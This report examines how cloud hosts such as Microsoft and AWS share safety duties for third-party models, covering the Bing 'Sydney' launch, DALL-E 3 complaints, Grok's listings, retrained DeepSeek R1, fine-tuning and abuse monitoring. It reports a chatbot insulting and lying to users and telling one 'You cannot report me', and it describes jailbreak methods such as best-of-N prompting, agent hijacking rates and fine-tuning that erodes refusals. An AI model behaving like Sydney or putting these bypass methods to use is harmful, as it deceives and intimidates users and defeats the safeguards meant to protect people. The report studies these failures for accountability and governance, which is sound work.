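Reputation also gives a host good reason to prevent an embarrassing answer in a product with its name on it, but much less reason to look for misuse by a customer's customer, which the public may never trace back to the host. It may even encourage the host to keep quiet about a fault it has found. The defenders are right that a strategic investor is well placed to catch problems, but the critics have the stronger argument about the contracts, because an investor that decides not to look breaks no published promise. A short clause requiring each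 host to test new models and send the results to the developer would cost little compared with the sums in these agreements.

### After OpenAI's exclusivity

While Azure was the only cloud with OpenAI's API, Microsoft could keep a model off every cloud platform by declining to sell it, although OpenAI could still offer it directly. Amazon and Google now sell OpenAI's models too, so a refusal by Microsoft would protect only Azure's customers and would send business to Microsoft's competitors.

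Customers who dislike one host's rules, such as Microsoft's on changing filters or Google's on logging prompts, can also look for a host with looser ones. Such conditions seem to affect sales. Mowshowitz lists problems with data retention for Claude Fable among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026. Hosts that compete for the same customers therefore have a reason to loosen their rules, unless the developer sets the same minimum for all of them. OpenAI is now better placed to do that because it can threaten to take a model to another cloud.

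Microsoft may have kept some power over when OpenAI launches products. According to Microsoft's summary, OpenAI can launch a product elsewhere before Azure only if Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support" the capabilities it needs. Read literally, that requires both conditions, so if Microsoft could run a new model but declined to because it considered the model unsafe, OpenAI could not launch it elsewhere first. This would let Microsoft delay a dangerous model, or delay a safe one for commercial reasons. However, the wording comes from a blog post, so the companies may have meant something simpler and the contract may differ.

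Withdrawing a model has become more complicated. If OpenAI found a dangerous fault in a model that all three clouds were selling, it would need each of them to stop, and each has a separate contract. Microsoft is the hardest case because its licence runs through 2032 and neither company's summary of the agreement mentions a right for OpenAI to recall a model.

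## Bing chat and Microsoft's image generator, 2021–2024

Alongside their investment agreements, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint board in 2021 to review new models before release. Two Microsoft products later tested this arrangement and the way both companies handled complaints. Bing's chatbot ran on GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's most capable language model. Copilot Designer, which makes pictures from written descriptions, ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. In both cases, Microsoft had built the product as well as hosting the model, so it could add filters, shorten conversations or take the product offline without waiting for OpenAI to act.

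### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft (2023) described the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI in a statement of October 26, 2023, for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The companies had established the board's procedures in 2021, when no law required such reviews. They also agreed on capability thresholds at which a model needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment". The phrase "downstream deployment" matters for hosts because it seems to cover putting OpenAI's model into a Microsoft product.

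Before each review, employees documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. They drew on Microsoft's internal AI standard and OpenAI's experience of releasing models, and included red-teaming results and outside evaluations where appropriate. The board also examined the model's capabilities. Microsoft stated that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process. After the board's review, Microsoft ran its own, which tested the model inside the finished product and checked whether the added protections worked.

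This division of work was reasonable because the board could judge a model once for both companies, while Microsoft checked the filters and instructions it had added. But Microsoft didn't give the thresholds or explain what would happen if the two companies disagreed. It is also unclear whether the board could block a release, and whether a small trial with real users counted as a deployment. If the board could only comment, a company could release a model against its advice.

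It is unclear whether the board still exists. Microsoft described it as active in October 2023, but the 2026 court testimony about it covered events in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's models now also run on Amazon's and Google's clouds, so a board shared only with Microsoft would no longer cover all the large hosts.

### Complaints from testers in India

Microsoft was testing a chatbot code-named Sydney well before it had GPT-4. It told Semafor the tests began in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the company started examining GPT-4 in late summer 2022. Its testers worked with OpenAI to provoke harmful answers from the model with no added safeguards, and used the results to plan protections for Bing. Other experts then tried to break the chat features before the public preview. Microsoft's description of how it identified harms covers this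 expert testing but omits the ordinary users in India who were trying a chatbot in the same months.

On November 23, 2022, one of those users, Deepa Gupta, posted a complaint on Microsoft's support forum. Gupta had told the chatbot that another AI project was better, then threatened to report its rude answers to Microsoft. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* reproduces the reply, which included "You cannot report me to anyone. No one will listen to you". The chatbot also called Elon Musk's tweet about buying Twitter a hoax. A second user, who had access from the second week of December to the first week of January, posted similar answers. Fortune (2023) couldn't confirm that Gupta's quotations were authentic, but found they resembled what users encountered after the public launch.

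Another forum user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. According to Semafor, the customer service representative answering questions on the forum asked whether the post was about Bing. Microsoft had apparently made the chatbot available to the public without telling the person who would receive the complaints.

### The launch of February 2023

Dixit (2023), in *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's team had cautioned Microsoft against rushing to release a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4. The two companies were competing as well as cooperating. Microsoft executives were reportedly worried when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, just as Microsoft was building OpenAI's models into its search engine.

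Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023. Users had to join a waiting list and sign in with a Microsoft account, which limited how many people a fault could affect. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that its researchers, engineers and policy experts had studied the potential harms and worked on ways to reduce them.

Users soon published conversations in which the chatbot produced insults and lies, sulked, and claimed to have identified its enemies. In the best known, published by New York Times journalist Kevin Roose, the chatbot called itself Sydney. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to five turns, each consisting of one question and one answer. Microsoft explained that very long chats could produce repetitive answers or depart from the intended tone. Restoring longer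 conversations took several months of work.

The limit was crude, but Microsoft could impose it quickly and without retraining GPT-4. Microsoft's explanation that it learned about the problem during the preview is harder to accept, because Gupta had posted a very similar exchange more than two months before the launch.

Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote after the launch that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback" of this kind. He later conceded that his team seemed to have missed some complaints. Semafor's reporter thought that executives could be forgiven for not reading a few forum posts, but that they should have expected trouble. In 2016 Microsoft had taken another chatbot offline in less than a day after it began posting racist abuse on Twitter. The excuse is fair, but the missed posts also show that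 Microsoft had no reliable way to get testers' complaints to executives.

### What Microsoft denied and later confirmed

Microsoft's first public statement left open whether the testers in India had used GPT-4. The tests may well have begun on earlier models in 2020, but that doesn't establish which model was running two years later. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw later told The New York Times that GPT-4 was not involved in the tests, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

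An April 2026 New Yorker investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that Microsoft had given users in India an early version of ChatGPT before finishing a mandatory safety review. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the reporters that it was "kind of completely ignored". According to the article, Tasha McCauley, then a member of OpenAI's board, learned of the incident when an employee asked her, as she was leaving a meeting, whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*.

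Madhyamam reports that after the article appeared, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, reversing Shaw's denial. Madhyamam doesn't report Microsoft admitting that it needed the joint board's clearance or that it went ahead without it. Those claims rest on The New Yorker's reporting and on former OpenAI staff. The confirmation doesn't prove that Gupta was talking to GPT-4 either, since Microsoft had also tested older models under the name Sydney.

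It is also unclear what OpenAI knew. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised against the India test, but also that Microsoft didn't disclose it to OpenAI's leadership. These claims are hard to reconcile unless someone below the leadership gave the advice. The passage that Mowshowitz quotes suggests instead that Altman knew about the test and didn't tell the directors. The Wall Street Journal's report, as Dixit summarised it, concerned the rush to put GPT-4 into Bing and didn't mention India. The evidence that OpenAI warned Microsoft about Bing is therefore stronger than the evidence that it objected to the India test specifically.

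### Testimony in Musk's lawsuit

More evidence emerged in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman went to trial in Oakland. Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI. She testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026), a short item in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. The local news site Piedmont Exedra covered her testimony in more detail but didn't mention India. Her statement fits The New Yorker's report, though it may reflect what she heard inside OpenAI more than what she saw.

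The court also heard that OpenAI had tried to avoid a safety review. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that a nonprofit's board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

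KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Musk had accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission, so the verdict didn't settle whether either company skipped a review. But if Campbell and Murati are both right, Microsoft bypassed the board for one model and OpenAI was prepared to bypass it for another. The board would then have been weak because both companies could treat its approval as optional, which is a simpler reason than the division between developer and host.

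### Why the review didn't stop Bing

The India test looks like a failure of enforcement. The companies had a rule requiring a review, and the employee who spoke to McCauley evidently thought Microsoft had broken it. But Microsoft published the rule's wording only in 2023, so the rule may have been narrower when the test took place a year earlier. Still, no account of the test mentions a penalty, a pause or even a formal objection from OpenAI.

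OpenAI had little leverage over Microsoft. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's models, and a few of its teams had access to the code and weights, according to the Journal's reporting in Lokmat Times. Microsoft could presumably run GPT-4 in Bing without OpenAI having to enable it. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing, and less than a month before the Bing launch it had agreed to a new Microsoft investment, reportedly of about $10 billion. That would have made it awkward to threaten its largest backer over a trial in one country. OpenAI's directors might have been more willing to object, since they answered for a nonprofit mission, but Altman apparently didn't tell them.

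The February launch was a different kind of failure, because the companies may have followed their own procedure. Microsoft stated that GPT-4 had gone through the joint review, but it was free to ignore OpenAI's warning. The procedure needed a rule that let the developer delay a product it considered unready, or at least required the host to answer the developer's objections in writing before going ahead. Microsoft's own product review should have been the better place to catch the hostile answers, because they emerged in long conversations inside Bing. Microsoft either didn't test enough of those conversations or didn't treat the results as a reason to wait.

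Microsoft can reasonably defend the launch itself. A preview with a waiting list is meant to expose faults before general release, and the hostile conversations harmed Microsoft's reputation more than the people who had them. The Decoder, though critical, conceded that society may need contact with such systems to learn how to use them. But this defence holds only if someone reads the complaints, and in India Microsoft took the risks of testing on the public and then missed much of what it could have learned.

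Semafor also cited Reid Blackman, an AI ethics consultant, who argued that companies won't make large financial sacrifices for safety unless the law requires them to. The Bing case supports this, at least for a company trying to take customers from Google. The joint board had no legal force, and Microsoft would have lost its lead if it had delayed in early 2023.

### Shane Jones's reports about DALL-E 3

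The second case began with a complaint from Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft who worked on consumer AI products. He started testing Copilot Designer on his own initiative in November 2023, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), his letter to Microsoft's directors, is the fullest account and includes his earlier letters as attachments.

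Around the start of December, Jones found a weakness that let users get past some of DALL-E 3's guardrails. He reported it to Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI himself, and he did. He says the weakness was still there on December 14, when he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3 in its own products and API. After he told his superiors about the letter, his manager passed on a demand from Microsoft's legal department that he delete it immediately, and he complied. The manager said the lawyers would soon email him their reasons, but Jones writes that they never did.

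In late January 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that an online group had allegedly used products such as Microsoft Designer to make sexually explicit fake images of Taylor Swift. On January 30 Jones wrote to Senators Patty Murray and Maria Cantwell, Representative Adam Smith and Washington State's attorney general, Bob Ferguson. He argued that Microsoft had known about DALL-E 3's weaknesses and the potential for this kind of abuse. He didn't show that the group had used the weakness he had reported.

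Jones then focused on what Copilot Designer produced from harmless prompts. In an internal post on February 14, he wrote that the prompt "car accident" had produced a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car. He also complained of photorealistic pictures of teenagers with assault rifles. The post, in which he asked Microsoft to withdraw the product temporarily, drew more than 70,000 views. He met the managers responsible for the product, and later the staff of a Senate committee. When Microsoft wouldn't withdraw the product, he suggested that it add warnings and raise the age rating of its Android app from "E for Everyone" to 17 and over.

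On March 6, Jones wrote to Lina Khan at the FTC and to the committee of Microsoft's board that oversees public policy. He complained that Microsoft was marketing its image generator as safe, including for children, despite known risks, according to ABC17 News' *Microsoft employee*. The FTC confirmed receiving the letter but declined to comment further, according to Fortune (2024). Microsoft replied that it had "robust internal reporting channels" for such problems, The Durango Herald reported. Jones said Microsoft had by then neither taken the product offline nor added adequate warnings.

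Jones's complaint about harmless requests is stronger than his claim about the guardrails, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone defeated a filter and CNBC had successfully repeated his tests. OpenAI had also acknowledged a related fault in documentation published in October 2023, which said that an early version of DALL-E 3 sometimes produced suggestive images, particularly of women, from innocent prompts. Jones's evidence suggests that the fault persisted in the version Microsoft was selling. Microsoft's filters were partly effective, however, since he found that Copilot Designer was fairly good at catching widespread gun violence and blood.

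### A complaint without an owner

Microsoft was right that OpenAI needed to hear about a weakness in DALL-E 3. OpenAI offered the model in its own products and through its API, so a repair made only in Copilot Designer would have left other users exposed. But Microsoft was still responsible for its own product after the referral. Even if the fault lay in the model, Microsoft controlled the filters, warnings and age rating, and could withdraw the product. Jones needed one person at Microsoft to take responsibility for his report until both companies had finished with it, but he never found one.

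According to Jones, employees could email Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which forwarded messages to five people, but they received no tracking number or promised response time. He said a senior manager for Copilot Designer told him that the office didn't pass reports about its products on to them. This is one employee's experience, and Microsoft may have had other channels that he didn't know about. If the manager was right, Jones could have kept sending examples for months without reaching the engineers who could fix the problems.

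The office may not have been equipped to decide whether a particular image generator should stay online over a weekend. In March 2023, a month after the Bing launch, Fortune (2023) cited a report that Microsoft had laid off one of its responsible AI teams. The office that remained set broad principles and frameworks, which is useful but different work.

Jones contrasted this with Microsoft's handling of cybersecurity, which had a well-established system for receiving and responding to reports. Microsoft knew AI models needed something similar. In its October 2023 statement, it said it was working with other companies on guidance for disclosing vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities in frontier models. Jones made his first report about five weeks later, before he or Microsoft had much of a procedure to follow.

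He also pointed to Google, which had recently stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people after it produced offensive ones. Google owned both the model and the product, so it didn't have to settle who was at fault. Microsoft could still have suspended its own product, but the split between Microsoft and OpenAI made it easier to do nothing, especially because Microsoft would have lost users while DALL-E 3 remained available from OpenAI.

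The deleted letter raises a separate problem because Microsoft was an investor in OpenAI. Jones had addressed the letter to the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, whose duty was to humanity, and Microsoft had a commercial interest in keeping DALL-E 3 available. He asked Microsoft's board to commission an independent investigation into whether the company's lawyers had interfered with OpenAI's directors. A company may have good reasons to stop an employee from publicising an unfixed weakness, and Microsoft may have thought that Jones should use private channels. But Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board at the time and could easily have delivered the letter, and three months later Jones still didn't know whether it had.

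## Grok, DeepSeek and fine-tuning: when a host or customer changes the safeguards

Microsoft could add protections to Bing and Copilot Designer because it had built those products around OpenAI's models. A host can also add filters or standing instructions to a model it only resells. If it has the weights and permission to change them, it can also retrain the model, and customers can retrain some hosted models through the host's services. After any of these changes, people may be using a version the original developer never tested. Microsoft has added safeguards to the Grok models and retrained DeepSeek's R1.

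### Testing Grok 4 before selling it

Grok is a family of models from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Microsoft began selling Grok 3 in May 2025, after its chief executive, Satya Nadella, pushed to have it ready for a company conference, according to Çıtak (2025), in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*. Microsoft told developers in *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry* (2025) that they could "dial the safety settings up or down", from maximum openness for research to strict limits for a public app.

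Microsoft was more careful with Grok 4. xAI released the model in July 2025, days after the Grok chatbot had posted pro-Hitler messages on X. Çıtak, relaying a report by The Verge, writes that the messages caused considerable concern inside Microsoft, which was preparing to sell the new model. Microsoft red-teamed Grok 4 throughout July. One source described some of the early results as "very ugly", and by August Microsoft was planning a private preview for a small number of customers. The company would not comment on the record, so this account depends on unnamed sources, but Microsoft later published findings that were consistent with it.

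Microsoft could not rely on a public safety report from xAI during those first weeks. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that xAI had launched the model without a system card, the report on tests and risks that leading developers normally publish. xAI published one later, but in July a host that relied only on the developer's documents would have had no such report to review.

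Grok 4 reached Azure in September 2025. Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* describes a month of joint work with xAI and a set of safety tests and compliance checks. Microsoft turned on its own filter, Azure AI Content Safety, by default and included it in the price. It charged $5.50 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text). xAI had charged $3 on its own service at launch, according to Willison (2025). The filter may explain only part of that difference, but customers could pay less by using xAI's service without Microsoft's safeguards.

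Microsoft published the test results in the model's catalogue entry, *Grok 4* (2025). It had found the model "less aligned" than the others it had evaluated and sold directly. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. Microsoft advised customers to use the filter and write their own safety instructions. It also warned that Grok 4 might produce kinds of harmful content that the filter didn't cover, and told customers to run their own tests before putting the model into a product.

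### The same model on xAI's service

xAI reported much better results. For xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company wrote thousands of requests that showed clear criminal intent, translated them into several languages, and had another model judge the answers. Grok 4 answered almost none of them. Even when xAI added jailbreaks, it answered about 1% at most.

Both companies could be right, because they were probably measuring different things. xAI tested Grok with requests for help with crimes, while Microsoft's reviews of later Grok models mention hateful, sexual and violent content and the glorification of self-harm. A model can refuse to plan a robbery and still write racist jokes. Microsoft also ranked Grok against other models, which may have done even better.

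The two companies may also have tested Grok with different protections. xAI relies heavily on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. It found that putting its refusal policy there greatly reduced harmful answers, and that warning the model about jailbreaks made jailbreaks much less effective. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a fixed prompt that the company adds to every API request for that faster version of the model. These instructions are separate from the model's weights. If Microsoft tested Grok without them, it tested the model without one of its main safeguards, and a customer on Azure would have had to write a replacement.

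The pro-Hitler messages had already shown how much Grok's behaviour could depend on its instructions. An explanation published under Grok's name attributed them to prompts that included "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who replied that nobody could push other companies' models into Nazism with a small change to the system prompt. Bicking may have overstated how robust the other models were, but if a few sentences can change a model's behaviour that much, the company that writes them controls a large part of its safety. On a cloud service, that company may be the host or the customer.

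Moving Grok to Azure could also remove a safeguard against more serious harm. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, Grok 4 answered 60% of questions correctly through xAI's API, compared with 22.1% for human experts. xAI therefore put narrow filters for biological and chemical weapons on all its products. Microsoft's standard filter has no category for such weapons. Unless xAI's filters came with the model or Microsoft added its own equivalent, a customer who moved from xAI to Azure would have lost some protection against weapons, while gaining protection against offensive content. Neither company made clear in its account of the launch whether Grok on Azure had weapons filters.

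### From optional filters to compulsory ones

Microsoft tightened its rules as it listed more Grok models. The table shows the changes.

| Model | Arrival on Azure | Microsoft's safety finding | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | May 2025 | None in the announcement | Optional, adjustable filter |
| Grok 4 | September 2025 | "Less aligned" than other models | Filter on by default; customers advised to add safety instructions |
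| Grok 4.1 Fast | February 2026 | Less safe than other models; easier to jailbreak | Filter and safety instructions required; Microsoft's safety prompt always on |
| Grok 4.3 | May 2026 | Less safe than other models; easier to jailbreak | Filter and safety instructions required |
| Grok 4.6 | Later in 2026 | None in the listing | No specific filter named; customers told not to bypass built-in protections |

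The most useful addition was a safety prompt that customers could not disable. *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives* (Moneypenny, 2026) announced that Microsoft would apply it to Grok 4.1. Microsoft had adopted xAI's own approach and taken over a job it had previously left to customers. A customer's instructions can still conflict with the prompt, and a jailbreak is an attempt to make the model ignore it.

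In *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning*, its listing for one version of Grok 4.1, Microsoft requires customers to use both the filter and safety instructions, but concedes that these "will probably not mitigate all the risks". It repeats the concession in its listings for Grok 4.20 (*Grok-4.20 Reasoning*) and Grok 4.3 (*grok-4.3*). The Grok 4.3 listing also links to a chart in which jailbreaks succeed significantly more often against Grok than against other models.

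xAI's tests of Grok 4.20 again showed almost no harmful answers in chat, even under attack. The results for agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, were worse. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives a violation rate of 30% on AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks, compared with 14% for Grok 4 the year before. On a test in which hidden instructions try to take control of an agent, attacks succeeded 33% of the time, up from 2%. The tests may have changed between the two reports, so the rise is not a clean measurement. But a company that bought Grok for use as an agent would learn little from the excellent chat scores.

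By publishing its findings, Microsoft warned customers that one of the models it sells is less safe than the others, which sellers rarely do. The warning was useful to a bank choosing a model for its help desk. It did nothing to stop a customer who wanted a model that was easy to jailbreak, and the chart showed that customer which one to choose. Microsoft also left much of the remaining work to customers, who must test for harms its filter might miss, even though they have less information than Microsoft.

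Microsoft could more simply have refused to sell Grok on Azure, but xAI would have gone on selling it directly, without Microsoft's filter. Microsoft can therefore argue that businesses are safer buying Grok from it than from xAI. This argument is reasonable for offensive content but weaker for weapons, where xAI had the more specific filters. Microsoft also has a financial interest in the argument, since it earns money from selling Grok.

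Microsoft's later listing, *grok-4.6*, does not include the warning. It doesn't compare the model with others, mention jailbreak rates or tell customers to use Azure AI Content Safety. Grok 4.6 may have done better in Microsoft's tests, or Microsoft may have moved its findings elsewhere or shortened its listings. A customer who had relied on the earlier warnings would want to know which, but can't tell from the missing warning alone.

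Microsoft went further when it began testing Grok in its own Copilot assistant for Word, Excel and PowerPoint in September 2026, as Windows Central's *Grok is officially inside Microsoft Word and Excel* reported. Grok runs there under Microsoft's system prompts and guardrails, and an organisation's administrator has to enable it first. Microsoft excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and the countries of the European Free Trade Association, such as Norway and Switzerland, from the trial. Microsoft has to write the model's safety instructions in this case because office workers cannot be expected to do so.

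### Retraining DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, which let other companies change the model itself rather than only add filters and prompts. On many political subjects, R1 avoided the question or gave the official Chinese position. Western companies also doubted how well it refused dangerous requests, and two of them published retrained versions within a few months.

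In February 2025, the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 intended to remove Chinese government censorship. According to Perplexity's announcement, human experts identified about 300 censored topics, and the company collected 40,000 prompts in several languages to train the model to answer questions about them. One example was a question the original R1 had evaded, about how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. Perplexity tested the new model on more than 1,000 sensitive questions and checked that it was still good at mathematics and reasoning. It did not present R1 1776 as better at refusing dangerous requests.

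Microsoft wanted its version of R1, MAI-DS-R1, to have fewer of what its model documentation calls "CCP-aligned restrictions", meaning those that follow the line of the Chinese Communist Party, and better protection against harm. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* lists training data for both aims: 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3, a public training collection, and about 350,000 examples in many languages on subjects where people had reported bias. Microsoft used R1 to write the reasoning and answers, which presumably helped the new model keep R1's abilities.

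Microsoft reported in April 2025 that MAI-DS-R1 had a response rate of about 99% on previously blocked topics, level with R1 1776 and a little over twice the rate of the original R1. It also reported that MAI-DS-R1 did better than R1 1776 on safety benchmarks. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the test for harmful answers measured how often unsafe content got through in eight categories, including chemical and biological threats, cybercrime and harassment. Microsoft said the model remained restrictive about clearly harmful requests, such as those for instructions for violence, but might still have inherited limitations from R1.

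These comparisons need some caution because Microsoft chose the training data and the tests, and compared its own model with a competitor's. Perplexity was also trying to solve a narrower problem. Microsoft trained its model on 110,000 safety examples, so one would expect it to do better on safety than a model trained without them.

### Safer by whose standard

The two companies treated a refusal about Taiwan as a fault. DeepSeek, which has to follow Chinese rules on political content, could reasonably call the same refusal a working safeguard. When a host removes it, the model becomes more useful to a historian in London but illegal to offer in Beijing. Whether the changed model is safer depends on which government, company or user is judging.

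People disagree about how models should handle politics, but almost everyone agrees that working instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous, whoever asks for them and wherever the server is. By that standard, MAI-DS-R1 was an attempt to make R1 safer, and Microsoft's results suggest that it succeeded to some degree. R1 1776, which was meant to make R1 more open, may have left the model's weak protection against dangerous requests roughly unchanged or weakened it further. Perplexity's published tests focused on other things.

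Calling the data "safety" data can blur this difference. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many hosts. Its page *MAI DS R1* calls the 350,000 examples "safety-alignment samples", though Microsoft had described them as covering topics with reported biases. Someone choosing a model from OpenRouter's description would think that Microsoft had used about four times as much safety data as it had.

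A safer copy also protects only the people who use it. No provider has served Microsoft's version, MAI-DS-R1, through OpenRouter since December 12, 2025, while the original R1 is still free to download. Microsoft finished collecting data for its version in March 2025 and did not plan to add more, according to its *MAI-DS-R1-FP8 data summary card*. If researchers find a new jailbreak for R1, DeepSeek can correct its next model, but Microsoft and Perplexity would have to correct their own copies. Under some laws, anyone who makes a large enough change to a model also takes on a developer's duties.

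### Fine-tuning through a host

A customer can also change a model without holding its weights. The host trains a private copy of the model on the customer's examples and runs it for that customer. An insurer might use this service to make the model write claims letters in the company's style. The host is then serving a model that neither it nor the developer designed, and a malicious customer could use the same service to train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

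When customers fine-tune OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft runs the safety checks. Its 2025 documentation describes the process for GPT-4o and related models. Before training starts, Microsoft scans the customer's training examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds too much, it cancels the job and tells the customer which category caused the problem. Otherwise, it trains a copy of the model and tests it in simulated conversations. If the copy gives harmful answers too often, Microsoft does not let the customer deploy it. A copy that passes runs behind Azure's usual filters, which some customers can get permission to loosen.

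This design is sensible because the second test can catch problems that nobody could see in the training examples. But its categories are those of Microsoft's general content filter, so a fine-tuned copy that had become more willing to explain how to make a chemical weapon could in principle pass if its language was polite and non-violent.

Newer kinds of fine-tuning make the second test more important. In May 2026 Microsoft moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to what it calls "gated" general availability. In this method the customer supplies questions and a way of scoring answers, and the model learns from its own answers that score well. A scan of the customer's file can check the questions but not those answers, because the model hasn't produced them yet. Restricting who may use the method, as "gated" implies, partly makes up for this gap.

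In 2024, AWS began letting Bedrock customers fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, a small Claude model. The customer's examples stayed inside AWS, and the customer received a private copy of the tuned model. Anthropic said at the time that its fine-tuning technique preserved the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs. But Anthropic could not easily confirm this for a particular customer's copy, because it has no access to the AWS account where Claude runs on Bedrock. Only AWS or the customer could therefore screen the examples, test the finished copy or refuse to deploy it.

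Azure and Bedrock thus both exclude the developer from the decision about an individual fine-tuned copy. The developer can still choose which models to offer for fine-tuning and by what method, which may be its most effective control, but after that it has to rely on the host's tests.

### Harmless examples and weaker refusals

Scanning training data for harmful examples is not enough, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers. They compared how often each model fully complied with harmful requests before and after. The rate rose from about 5% to about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from below 1% to about 16% for a small version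 of Meta's Llama 2.

Fine-tuning probably weakens refusals because it adjusts the same weights that hold the model's training to refuse. If every new example shows a helpful answer to a request, the model is trained further to comply but not to refuse. The insurer's claims letters contain nothing dangerous, but they also include no requests that the model should refuse.

The figures show that a clean training file is weak evidence of a safe model, so Microsoft's test of the finished copy matters more than its scan of the data. They aren't a forecast for GPT-5 or a current Claude model, because the two models tested are now old and developers have had time to improve their methods. Mixing examples of refusals into the training data can help, but in the study it did not fully restore the original protection.

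The developer's published results go out of date for the same reason. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, having tested one set of weights, usually with a particular system prompt. The insurer's copy has different weights, so the 99% was not measured on the model that the insurer's customers use. That copy may still refuse 99% of such requests, or only 80%, and finding out requires a new test. xAI's published results for Grok have much the same problem on Azure, because Microsoft supplies the prompt and filters there, even though the weights may be xAI's.

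The host is usually best placed to run that test because it has the fine-tuned copy, already has test questions for the original model, and can compare the two models. A small customer may have neither the questions nor anyone qualified to judge the answers. The host would also have to repeat the test when someone discovers a new jailbreak. A developer can fix its own model, but private copies that customers made earlier still have the old weights, and each customer would have to fine-tune the repaired model from the beginning to get the fix.

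## Abuse monitoring on Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure

Tests show how a model responds to requests, but not who will make them or why. Companies learn that from abuse monitoring once customers are using the model, and how much they learn depends on how much traffic they keep and who may read it. When a cloud host runs the service, the developer usually sees none of the traffic, so AWS and Microsoft do most of the monitoring for the models they run. AWS rewrote its rules for Anthropic's strongest models twice in 2026 because Anthropic wanted more monitoring and many customers wanted less.

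### Misuse that no single request reveals

Some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of one prompt in the hope that one works. If each version had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeded would be about 95%. A classifier that checks requests one at a time has no record of the earlier attempts, so it would miss a pattern that is obvious when all 300 are viewed together.

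Other misuse may contain no forbidden request. A spying or extortion campaign consists of many small tasks, most of which resemble ordinary technical work. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can extend over several sessions and accounts. Someone therefore has to store the traffic long enough to compare it, rather than check each exchange and then discard it. Anthropic also mentions thieves who use a company's stolen credentials. Their requests may look normal individually and stand out only when compared with what that company usually sends.

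A developer with no access to the traffic cannot make these comparisons. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, and it can study attacks on its own service, where some of the same attackers will probably appear. But Anthropic will learn of a campaign run entirely on Bedrock only if AWS, the customer or a victim reports it.

### Why customers want nobody to look

Many customers have good reasons for refusing this kind of monitoring. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including large US banks, and found that those in regulated industries often have rules on who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. These customers wanted any human review done by their own employees, who were already trained and cleared to see such material.

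Storage is a problem even if nobody reads the stored data, because a company that lets another supplier hold its data may have to notify all its customers, change its contracts and audit the new supplier. A bank that already stores its records with AWS has done this work for AWS, but not for Anthropic.

A host can't keep a bank's traffic private and also look for a thief who has taken over the bank's account. The thief and the bank use the same credentials, so the host would have to examine the traffic to tell them apart.

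### What AWS keeps

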